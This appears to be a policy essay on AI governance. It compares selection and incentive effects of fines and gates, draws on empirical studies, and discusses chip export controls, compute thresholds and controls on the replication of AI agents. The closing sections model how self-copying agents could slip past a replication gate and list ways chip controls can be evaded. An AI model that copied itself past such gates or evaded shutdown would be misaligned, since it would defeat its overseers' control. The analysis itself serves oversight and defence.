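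Some traits of AI models persist in the models derived from them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and traced which were derived from which. Models from the same family resembled each other significantly. But the study compared traits using the models' metadata and model cards, the descriptions that accompany them, so it is weak evidence that safe behaviour survives fine-tuning. It also doesn't cover companies' testing practices.

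Selection does best when a policy is repealed. Suppose the fine of 3 has brought careful developers to half the market by selection, and a new government abolishes it. Their share then falls slowly, taking about 21 rounds to return to 1%. Developers who were careful only because of the fine become fast again in the next round. The gate's effect lasts even longer. If the gate is removed after seven rounds, careful developers keep their majority for another 44 rounds, provided no new fast companies enter.

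A government that expects to lose power might therefore prefer a short, strict gate to a fine. But fast copying can also undo the gate's effect once the rule is gone, because the surviving companies can adopt a rival's faster methods. Those methods can then spread before fast companies outgrow the rest. Methods seem to spread quickly in AI. Patience reports that Meta released its first frontier model in October 2026, joining OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three days later published the weights of a different model for anyone to use. The lasting benefit of selection is therefore likely to be smaller than the example suggests.

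### A few large developers

The example assumes there are many developers of each type, so that luck averages out. Becker's result depends on the same assumption, because a market of many inert households responds to a price even though a single inert household may not. *Evolutionary Model of the Growth and Size of Firms* (2012) adds that a monopoly market evolves much more slowly than a free one.

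Suppose there are five developers of equal size, one careful and four fast. If a fast one fails and its customers spread evenly over the rest, the careful developer's share rises from 20% to 25%. If another fast developer buys the failed company and keeps its customers, the careful developer's share stays at 20%. Tom Wheeler warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals this way unless regulators act first.

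Chance matters more as well. An expected fine of 3 might be a fine of 30 with a one-in-ten chance of detection. With five fast developers, there is a 59% chance that the regulator catches none of them in a given round, and any developer it does catch loses three rounds' earnings. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to show how long luck can last. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A careless AI company that has avoided disaster for a decade may likewise owe its survival to luck.

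Commentators disagree about how many companies matter at the frontier. Parekh calls it a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) uses the same phrase but describes OpenAI as trapped by its valuation. *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive* (Jones, 2026) presents a technology trade association's study, which found that competitors keep overtaking market leaders and that prices are plunging. The association has an interest in that conclusion, but it could be right about the leaders. Selection can work through changes in market share even if no large company closes.

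The number of companies may also change. Gahntz (2026) argues in *Who Wins AI?* that the market's structure is not settled, and describes futures ranging from cheap, generic models made by many companies to a frontier that only the largest can afford. Selection would have more developers to act on in the first of these futures. Policy can affect which future comes about. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics fear a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power while others are trying to catch up.

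There are only a few frontier companies for now, which favours changing their incentives over waiting for careless ones to shrink. A regulator can watch a handful of firms closely and negotiate with the people who run them. The response may still be all or nothing, because it depends on a few boards. Gates remain useful because they can act on individual models, and even a single company produces many versions. But the people who modify open-weight models are numerous and hard to fine, so what hosting sites and users choose to copy may matter more than any penalty.

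### A diagnostic for policymakers

A regulator who does not know how developers will respond has reason to err on the strict side, as long as inspectors can tell careful developers from careless ones. In the worked example, if developers respond, a fine of 6 costs little more than a fine of 3, because they all become careful and nobody pays. If they do not respond, the larger fine saves 28 rounds. But if inspectors often cannot tell the two groups apart, a heavy fine also punishes careful developers, and a strict gate shuts them out.

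The table sets out what to ask before choosing an instrument. The last column gives a judgement about frontier AI in December 2026.

| Question | If yes | If no | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers weigh future penalties when they plan? | A fine just above the gain from haste can work, even before anyone pays it | Use a gate or a much larger fine | They plan years ahead, but may doubt that penalties will come |
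| Can the regulator estimate the gain from haste? | Set the fine above it | Prefer a gate | Only roughly |
| Can investors cover losses for years? | Do not rely on fines to shrink careless firms | Fines can also work through selection | Yes, for the largest companies |
| Does anyone already follow the careful practice? | Selection and imitation can spread it | Pay for it or require it first | Depends on the practice |
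| Does the practice persist across model generations? | Selection can accumulate | Keep the penalty in place or check every model | Models in a family resemble each other; company habits are less certain |
| Is repeal likely? | Prefer measures that change who is in the market | Incentives can be enough | Fast copying would shorten any lasting benefit |
| Are there many developers of similar size? | Changes in market share can do much of the work | Target decisions inside companies and individual models | No, though many people modify open models |

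## Studies that measured the two effects separately

The worked example used made-up fines and market shares. Researchers in other fields have measured both effects from real records. To isolate the incentive effect, they often followed the same people or firms before and after a policy change.

### The same workers under new pay

In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, moved its installers in stages from hourly wages to piece rates. The new scheme paid about $20 for each piece of glass fitted, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) found that output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the same people fitting more glass.

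An earlier working paper with the same title (Lazear 1996) sets out the calculation, using monthly records for 3,707 installers over 19 months. After adjusting for month and year, Lazear found that piece rates raised the logarithm of daily output by 0.36. The figure fell to 0.20 when Lazear gave each installer a separate baseline, so that the calculation compared people only with themselves. The working paper treats these figures as gains of 36% and 20%, but an exact conversion gives about 43% and 22%, which is close to the published result.

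The other half of the gain came largely from changes in who worked there. Safelite employed only about 2,000 of the installers in the study at any one time, so selection through turnover could have a large effect. After the switch, monthly departures rose by about a fifth, and productive installers became less likely to leave relative to unproductive ones.

Paid sick leave fell by almost 60%, but individual installers took about as much as before, so nearly all of the fall came from turnover. The company's change in pay therefore reduced sick leave almost entirely through selection, even though about half of the rise in output came from incentives. An AI rule might likewise improve testing through one of these effects and incident reporting through the other.

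Learning may have inflated the incentive half. Shaw and Lazear, using data from an autoglass company, found that output was 53% higher after a year in the job than at the start. Every installer Lazear observed both before and after the switch had also gained experience, and his comparison could not separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the switch. The selection half is what remains of the total gain after subtracting the incentive half, so it may include other effects, such as that of the order in which Safelite's managers chose to switch its branches.

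Random assignment removes some of these doubts. *Inducing Positive Sorting through Performance Pay* describes a trial that Christina Brown and Tahir Andrabi ran with about 7,000 teachers in 243 schools in Pakistan. They combined random assignment with teachers' own choices between contracts, so they could measure both which teachers performance pay attracted and how it changed teaching. Its total effect on test scores, including the effect of attracting better teachers, was about twice its direct effect on existing staff.

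That doubling is what one school can gain. A whole country might gain less, because some of the teachers who moved to performance pay left other schools. If every school adopted the same contract, the gain from sorting would depend on drawing better people into teaching or driving worse ones out. The same problem arises in AI policy if a country shuts out careless developers and they sell their models elsewhere.

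Selection can also fail to help. Guiteras and Jack, in *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, studied casual workers in rural Malawi. Each worker named the lowest piece rate they would accept, and the researchers then drew the actual rate at random. The incentive effect is the difference in output between workers who named the same minimum but drew different rates. The selection effect is the difference between workers who drew the same rate but had named different minimums. Higher rates raised output but did not attract more productive workers, and the men they attracted were less productive on average. The design separates the two effects unusually cleanly, but the study covers only short-term manual work, where people may have little reason to sort themselves by skill.

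### Governors who cannot run again

Elections can improve government by letting voters choose good people or by giving incumbents a reason to perform. In 1999 the political scientist James Fearon emphasised that voters may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Voters who still think the incumbent is the best person available have reason to re-elect that person even after a disappointing term, which weakens the threat of removal. In many other models the two go together, because an incumbent who wants to look competent has to work hard.

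Term limits let researchers measure the two effects separately. In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) studied fourteen American states that had limited governors to one term and later allowed two. The baseline is governors limited to one term, who cannot run for re-election. First-term governors who can run again have won the same number of elections but have a stronger incentive to please voters, so any better performance points to incentives. Re-elected governors in their last term have no more incentive than the baseline group, but voters have already had a chance to remove the weak ones, so any better performance points to selection.

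To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose that half of new governors are competent. Competent governors always succeed if they work hard and succeed 60% of the time if they coast, while incompetent ones always fail. Voters re-elect only governors who succeeded.

| Governor | Chance of being competent | Effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and only term | 50% | Low | 30% |
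| First term, may run again | 50% | High | 50% |
| Last term after re-election | 100% | Low | 60% |
| Re-elected and may run again | 100% | High | 100% |

Incentives alone add 20 points to the baseline and selection alone adds 30, but together they add 70. The extra 20 points arise because effort achieves more when the governor is competent. Assigning those points to either effect would be arbitrary, so some of a policy's results cannot be separated into the two effects.

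In the real data, from 1950 to 2000, the two effects were about the same size. Compared with the baseline group, governors who could run again kept state spending per person about 5% lower and taxes about 4% lower. Re-elected governors in their last term kept spending about 4% lower and taxes about 3% lower. Economic growth was 0.66 percentage points higher under governors who could run again and 0.45 points higher under the re-elected group, though the second estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. Low taxes and spending are a debatable measure of good government, since someone who wants more public services could see them as a failure.

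Separating the two effects helped explain why an earlier finding had faded. Researchers had found that governors who could not run again taxed and spent more than others, but the difference shrank over the decades. Alt and colleagues attribute this to states beginning to allow a second term. More of the governors in their last term had then been re-elected, and their greater competence offset their weaker incentives. Anyone who looked only at the average difference would have concluded that governors no longer responded to the prospect of re-election.

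The study cannot separate selection from learning in its competence figure, because second-term governors have both won re-election and gained a full term's experience. The same problem would arise with AI developers that have passed several years of inspections. They may be careful because inspectors have already removed the careless companies, or because repeated inspections have taught their staff what to look for.

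Strong incentives can also make selection harder. Smart and Sturm's *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* models politicians whose preferences may differ from voters'. Politicians who have less to gain from re-election follow their own preferences more openly, so voters can see whom to remove. A two-term limit can therefore leave voters better off even though it weakens incentives. If a heavy fine led careless AI developers to imitate careful ones only while inspectors were watching, a regulator deciding whom to refuse a licence would have a similar problem.

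In some cases one effect clearly dominates. Alt and colleagues cite research finding that higher pay improved Italian mayors' performance mostly by attracting more competent people. They also cite research finding that judges sentenced more harshly if they had to win competitive partisan elections. That difference came mainly from the judges' incentives and less from who became a judge.

### Cleaner factories or different factories

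Air pollution from American manufacturing fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew. Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?*, asked how much of the fall came from making things more cleanly and how much from making different things. Their method divides the change in pollution into three parts:

change in pollution = effect of total output + effect of the mix of products + effect of pollution per unit of each product

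Shapiro and Walker (2015, working-paper version) separated the two effects by calculating how much each of 1,440 products polluted per dollar of output in 1990, then working out what pollution would have been in later years if those rates had stayed the same. Emissions of nitrogen oxides would have risen by 20 to 30%, whether or not the mix of products had changed. They actually fell by almost 50%. Nearly all of the fall therefore came from lower pollution per dollar of output within each product, and almost none came from shifts between dirty and clean products.

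This may reflect selection as well as incentives, because many factories can make the same product. Suppose two plants each make half of the country's steel wire, and one emits 1 unit of pollution per tonne while the other emits 3. If the dirtier plant closes and the cleaner one takes over its orders, pollution per tonne of wire falls by half. The calculation would record the whole fall as cleaner production of steel wire, even though no plant changed how it works. The study shows that selection between products hardly mattered, but its breakdown does not measure selection between plants making the same product.

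Shapiro and Walker then built an economic model to find out why pollution per product fell. They estimated that environmental regulatory pressure on manufacturers, expressed as an implicit tax on each tonne of pollution, more than doubled over the period. They attributed most of the fall in emissions to this pressure and little to productivity or trade. Carbon dioxide is a useful check because American rules did not yet limit it, and its implicit tax barely changed. But firms in the model can enter, close and take business from one another as well as clean up, so the estimated effect of regulation includes both selection and incentives.

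### Whether treaties change the states that sign them

States mostly keep the treaties they sign, perhaps because they sign only those they would have kept anyway. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) examined Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, whose signatories promise not to restrict current-account payments, such as payments for imports. The political scientist Beth Simmons had estimated in 2000 that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. When von Stein used a statistical model that allows for unobserved reasons for signing, the estimate fell to 13 points. She concluded that signing itself did little to constrain states.

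Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can affect both which governments sign and how they behave afterwards. Signing takes political effort, and breaking the promise later damages a government's reputation, so governments that do not expect to comply have little reason to sign. The risk to their reputation gives governments that do sign an extra reason to comply when circumstances become difficult.

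They also objected that von Stein had changed several parts of the calculation at once, including how it accounted for the time since a country's last restriction. When they kept her model but assumed that no unobserved factors affected who signed, the estimate for a country one year past its last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the gap between 27 and 13 points therefore came from other modelling choices.

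For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins matched signatories with very similar countries that did not sign. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 points less likely to impose restrictions, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1, which includes both earlier estimates. Matching also cannot correct for unmeasured differences between countries. About a third of the 66 signatories had no close enough match, so the result does not cover them.

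In the screening Von Stein describes, willing states sign a treaty and unwilling ones do not, so signatories behave better than other states even though the treaty has changed neither which states exist nor how they behave. Screening is therefore not a selection effect, though the treaty could still change something if signing helps the willing states prosper or shows others whom to trust. Comparing AI companies that have signed a voluntary safety pledge with those that have not could mislead in the same way.

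Von Stein also found that states began to change their behavior several years before signing. Simmons and Hopkins think this may be part of the treaty's effect, since a government that plans to sign has reason to ensure it can comply. However, the change was small in their matched data, where signatories restricted payments 70.5% of the time four years before signing and 65.9% in the year before.

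### Estimating the split for an AI rule

Both effects were substantial in several of these settings. At Safelite and in the Pakistani schools, a study that followed only existing staff would have missed about half of the gain. None of these settings resembles frontier AI development, though. Safelite replaced hundreds of installers without disrupting its business, whereas the loss of one leading AI developer would change the whole market. The other studies also compared many more units than the handful of leading AI companies.

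A government could still prepare to measure both effects. Suppose that it plans to require outside tests before AI models are released. It should start collecting records before it announces the rule, because developers may change their conduct in advance. For each developer it needs s, the developer's share of AI use, and c, the share of its releases that had an outside test. If Δ means the change since the records began, then

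change in average testing = Σ s Δc + Σ c Δs + Σ Δs Δc

where Σ means adding up over all developers. Σ s Δc measures changes in developers' own testing, weighted by their original size, and corresponds to the incentive effect. Σ c Δs measures movements of customers towards developers that already tested more, and corresponds to the selection effect. Σ Δs Δc belongs to both, like the extra 20 points in the example of the governors.

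| Developer | Share of use before | Share of use after | Releases tested before | Releases tested after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% |

In this invented market, average testing rises from 48% to 62%. Developer A's reform adds 10 percentage points, and the movement of customers, mainly towards B, adds 5. The combined term subtracts 1 because A lost customers while it was improving. An evaluator who checked only whether each developer tested more would miss the 5 points from selection. The formula can also cover companies that enter or close, if the evaluator gives them a share of zero when they are absent and treats their testing rate as constant.

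The steel-wire example shows why the government should also do this calculation inside each company. Developer A's testing rate might have risen because its engineers began testing their models, or because managers dropped a product line that nobody had tested. The company-wide rate is the same in both cases, but dropping the untested line is selection among A's own products.

Like the Price equation, this arithmetic cannot show that the rule caused the change. To show that, the government needs to know what would have happened without the rule. It could randomly assign groups of smaller developers to different start dates, then compare those already covered with those still waiting. Customers might move between the groups in the meantime, so the comparison would be more reliable for developers' own testing than for market shares.

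To study a subsidy, the government could copy the Malawian design by asking each small developer for the lowest payment it would accept to publish its test results, and then drawing the payment at random. This would show whether higher payments improve the tests or mainly attract developers whose tests are poor. The lottery could work with hundreds of companies that adapt open-weight models.

A lottery can't give a precise answer when there are only four or five frontier companies. The best evidence for them may be each company's internal records, which could show whether it had planned a test before the government proposed the rule, and customers' purchasing records, which could show whether test results influenced their choice of model. The government would also need to keep measuring for several years, because large customers may be slow to change suppliers and an early evaluation would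 probably underestimate selection.

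## Controlling access to computing power and to copying

Many proposals for governing AI begin with computing power, or compute, because frontier developers, though few and hard to compare, all need advanced chips, and a government can count chips more easily than it can judge how carefully a company tests its models. Since every running copy of a model uses chips, controlling compute also gives partial control over copying.

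### Where a government can check the chips

A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips draws more than 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, so power records or satellite images can reveal it. Chips are also easier to control than published algorithms, which nobody can withdraw, because a seller can refuse to supply a chip. Very few companies make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A rule that binds these companies covers nearly the whole supply.

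Export licences are the oldest check. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restores licence requirements for several groups of countries, including China, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears that buyers there will pass chips on. It also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for licensing chips worldwide that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

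The US government still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, but Congress may restrict sales further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a bill that would ban sales of Blackwell, the next generation of chips, for at least 18 months. On December 3, the last lawmaker its supporters had to persuade agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed them. Other governments control different parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, have required licences to export some advanced chipmaking machines since 2023.

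A company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country, so the November rule also covers remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that wrote the earlier controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS (2026)). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. Cloud companies therefore have to find out who owns their customers. Those that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

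The rule defines "significant" using a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its score is about 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s. A company cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings, because the rule combines the scores of data centres that work together as one system.

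Neither check helps if the chips are not at their recorded locations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion that involved Nvidia. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills, would require a way to verify where chips are. Possible methods include inspections, statements from the companies holding them, and signals from the chips.

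A signal can establish location because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies using a secret key, and the server measures the time in between. Then

distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres. If smugglers had moved it to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. They could slow the reply, which would make the chip look farther away, but they could not speed it up. The method still fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine.

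The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, argues that the version a House committee passed in March has another weakness: it lists "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows the schedule can move the chips back before an inspection. The Commerce Department could avoid this by choosing signals instead of inspections or by inspecting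 without notice.

Reporting thresholds apply at a later stage, when a developer trains a model. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token, and the tokens are those in its training data. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California law signed later that year uses the same figure. It requires developers of models above the threshold to publish information about their safety, and it counts later training such as fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower figure of 10²⁵. It presumes that general-purpose models above that level carry systemic risk, so their developers must notify the European Commission,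 test the models and report serious incidents.

### What a compute gate selects on

None of these checks measures safety. Suppose two companies want to put the same chips in the same Singapore data centre. One is a Singaporean developer that tests its models thoroughly, and the other is an American developer that tests nothing. The Singaporean company needs a licence, but the American one may not, because the November rule exempts many transactions with companies headquartered in the United States. The rule depends on a company's nationality and the quantity of chips, while a training threshold depends on the size of a project.

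Selection makes an industry more careful only if careful developers grow faster than the others. Suppose two-fifths of developers are careful, both in countries that can buy chips freely and in countries that cannot. If chip controls shrink every developer in the restricted countries, two-fifths of the industry is still careful. If only a fifth of the restricted developers were careful, the controls would raise the careful share of the industry, but only because care differed by country. A government that relied on this difference would need evidence for it.

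The controls could still make AI safer indirectly. A government can watch five frontier developers more closely than fifty. A country whose companies are far ahead can also delay a risky model without losing its lead. But companies may still fear their domestic rivals even if their country is far ahead, so American companies might use the extra time to race each other.

A government could make access to chips depend on safety by attaching conditions to the licence, such as outside testing of any model that a customer trains on the chips. None of the November rule's changes that Morrison Foerster lists includes such a condition. This seems a missed opportunity, since a developer could ignore a fine for years but could not train a frontier model without chips.

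### How companies adapt

Compute controls also change developers' incentives, sometimes in ways governments do not want. After the controls of October 2022, Nvidia designed a chip for China, the H800, that kept most of the H100's speed but stayed within the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. The American government banned the H800 too a year later, but by then the Chinese company DeepSeek had obtained enough of them to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The technical report on V3 describes a run on 2,048 H800s, in which engineers set aside part of each chip to manage the slow connections. By the approximation above, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. DeepSeek would have wanted to save money anyway, but the shortage of chips gave it another reason to train efficiently.

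A training threshold encourages developers to reduce whatever it counts, which might mean using less compute or moving effort into something the threshold misses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a related measure called pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns high scores. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, and the tests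 behind the index used different settings, so small differences mean little. Kaplan still warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has risks of its own. A compute threshold that left out reinforcement learning would have the same fault, which is a good reason for California to count later training.

Companies that expect a restriction can stock up before it takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security left little time for that when it announced its November rule only four days before the rule took effect. The Chip Security Act, however, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require location checks on exported chips, so smugglers would have a strong reason to buy during that time.

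### How long a threshold lasts

Kaplan revealed on December 4, 2026 that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Those models would therefore fall outside the California definition, though any larger model would keep Anthropic itself subject to the law. The European threshold would still cover a model trained with, say, half of 10²⁶ operations.

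Fixed thresholds also lose their grip over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continues, a model that takes C operations to train today could be matched after t years with

C / 6ᵗ

operations. Two years from now, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with a thirty-sixth as many, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. To keep covering models of the same ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold tenfold about every 15 months. It would then catch more and more models that nobody considers dangerous, because ordinary projects also use a good deal of compute.

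The same arithmetic applies to the limit on renting chips. A Chinese customer that stays just under it can use about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If 40% of that capacity goes to useful work, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. After two years of efficiency gains, the customer could train an equally capable model in about three and a half months. A limit that prevents a customer from training a frontier model in 2026 might therefore allow it to train a model of the same capability by the end of 2028.

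This probably overstates what a small operation could do, because leading companies keep some of their methods secret and some methods are only useful in large projects. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves at most a tenth of the compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. In that case, a developer with 760 chips would gain less each year than the sixfold average suggests.

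backslashN (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that Kaplan's figures are "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because dangerous models may soon need too little compute for monitors to detect. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov seems right that the figures don't make monitoring useless yet. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today will need fewer than 10²⁶ in 16 months.

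### Why chips still matter

More efficient training has not led companies to buy fewer chips. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and related infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour for each H100, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Most of the rest presumably went to serving customers and to research, including experiments that make later training more efficient.

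Export controls restrict more than training thresholds do, because they limit all of a developer's work, not just one run. A domestic regulator could also monitor a developer's total computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log the chips, hours and purpose of every computing job and publish the share that went to making models more capable. In their example, that share is 66% normally and 20% under a slowdown. They concede that companies could cheat the basic version, but estimate that further auditing would keep the error to about 6%. Such a log would expose a developer that replaced one large training run with many small ones.

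Restricting a rival's total stock of chips also preserves a lead for longer than it keeps any particular ability out of the rival's reach. Suppose that the rival's stock stays the same for two years while the leader's grows fourfold a year. If better algorithms make both sides' chips 36 times as effective over that period, the rival can do what once took 36 times its stock. The leader, which now has 16 times as many chips as it started with, can do what once took 576 times its original stock. The restriction would work for a government that wants to stay ahead, but it would only delay the building of a dangerous model, even if the government's aim was to prevent anyone from building one.

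### Have the controls slowed China or helped it become independent?

Supporters of the controls can point to the size of China's data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of the largest has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use energy less efficiently. A rough conversion of this gap into time is

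delay in years = log(1/share) / log 6

For a share of 7%, better algorithms would take about a year and a half to let the Horinger site match what Colossus 2 can do today, if Huawei added no chips. The figure compares two sites rather than two countries, and Chinese developers can also use imported or rented chips, so the real delay may be shorter.

Critics of the controls can point to the same site, because it runs on Chinese chips. A ban on foreign chips pushes customers who might have preferred Nvidia to buy from Huawei, and their money pays for better factories. Western governments took a similar risk when they withheld technology from the Soviet bloc. But China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls cannot account for all of Huawei's growth.

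Both sides could be right about different periods. Suppose that China can import 10 units of computing capacity a year, and that its own factories now make 1 unit a year, growing by 20% annually. A complete ban ends the imports but raises the factories' growth to 60%. China then gets less new capacity than it would have without the ban in each of the first five years, and more from the sixth. Its total since the ban catches up in the eighth. The slowdown therefore matters more if the most dangerous models will arrive within five years, and substitution matters more if the contest lasts longer.

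The outcome also depends on which controls a government chooses. Chip controls increase the reward for making chips in China, while controls on chipmaking machines make that reward harder to earn. Without ASML's machines, Chinese factories cannot easily achieve the 60% growth in the example. Selling H200s case by case gives Chinese developers computing power now but less reason to buy from Huawei. Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls, so Horinger's size alone does not show how much either effect has mattered.

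### Putting reproduction in one place

A gate on copying is meant to control how many copies of a system exist and which versions they are. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) worked out such a gate for robots that evolve. Each robot has a digital specification that serves as its DNA. A computer combines the specifications of two successful robots, or alters one at random, and a factory builds the result. Eiben and colleagues warn that such robots could multiply until they exhausted local resources. Even robots bred for useful work might become harmful, for example by dismantling houses for the stones.

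Eiben and colleagues' main remedy is to let robots reproduce only in a central facility. Its operators could count the robots, limit daily production, test each new robot before releasing it, and shut the facility down to stop evolution altogether. They would have to check every new robot because later generations might lose the safe goals given to the first ones. They would also have to keep revising the controls, since selection would favour any robot that found a way round them. Eiben and colleagues consider it very unlikely that robots would learn to reproduce elsewhere, but as a second safeguard they suggest controlling the supply of some ingredient that robots need in order to function.

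Copying is harder to control for software than for robots, which have to be built in factories. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. But a copy does nothing until it runs on suitable hardware, so access to chips could be controlled instead. A cloud company that identified every customer and refused to rent to unsupervised agents would prevent many unauthorised copies from running, even if it could not prevent anyone from storing them.

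### Deciding when a system has begun to evolve

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call for controls on replication but leave regulators to decide which systems need them. Rana and Singh propose assessing systems for five properties: the four ingredients of evolution (replication, heredity, variation and selection) and access to an environment, for instance through a web browser or a cloud account. They say such assessments should start soon, citing Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent revise its own prompt, skills and memory while it works.

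They also list conditions that an agent should meet before release. The table matches each condition to the properties it would restrict, using an ordinary coding agent as an example.

| Property | How a coding agent might have it | Release condition |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | It starts helper agents | It may not obtain cloud servers or deploy itself without supervision |
| Heredity | The helpers receive its instructions and notes | Each version carries a digital signature that the developer can revoke |
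| Variation | It rewrites its instructions after a failure | A changed version needs a new signature |
| Selection | Its developer keeps whichever version scores best | None |
| Access | It runs commands and browses the web | It runs in a sealed environment, and an independent log records risky actions |

Rana and Singh would also require tests of whether people can still shut the agent down in unfamiliar conditions. They want lineage records to cover memories and tools as well as model weights. An investigator who found a fault in one version could use these records to trace every version that might have inherited it.

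An obvious weakness of the assessment is that Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but most of their conditions are simple prohibitions that do not specify how much of each property is too much. Many useful agents already have all five properties to some degree. A regulator could focus on whether the whole cycle can run without a person. The simulated market of question-answering agents had inherited prompts, variation and strong selection, but the experimenters did all the copying and could stop at any time. Since evolution needs all of the first four properties, reliable control over replication would be enough to stop it, even if the other three remained.

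That control does not have to be perfect. Let a be the number of copies each agent tries to make in a generation, and l the share of attempts that get past the gate. If each agent runs for one generation, the unauthorised population grows only if

a × l > 1

If an agent makes five attempts to copy itself (a = 5) and a tenth succeed (l = 0.1), it leaves half a copy on average, so its line dies out. But software can make far more attempts. If each agent makes 1,000, a gate that blocks 99% of them still lets the population grow tenfold each generation. Evasive variants also leave more copies, so l may rise with time. Limiting how much computing power an agent can obtain would help by reducing the number of attempts, and quickly shutting down any copies that got through would also help.

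### Downloadable weights

All of this assumes that somebody controls the machines the copies run on. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The developer can revoke a signature, but the user can run the model with software that never checks signatures. A user who fine-tunes the model may keep no record of its ancestry and can remove the original developer's safeguards. If a serious fault emerges later, a hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded.

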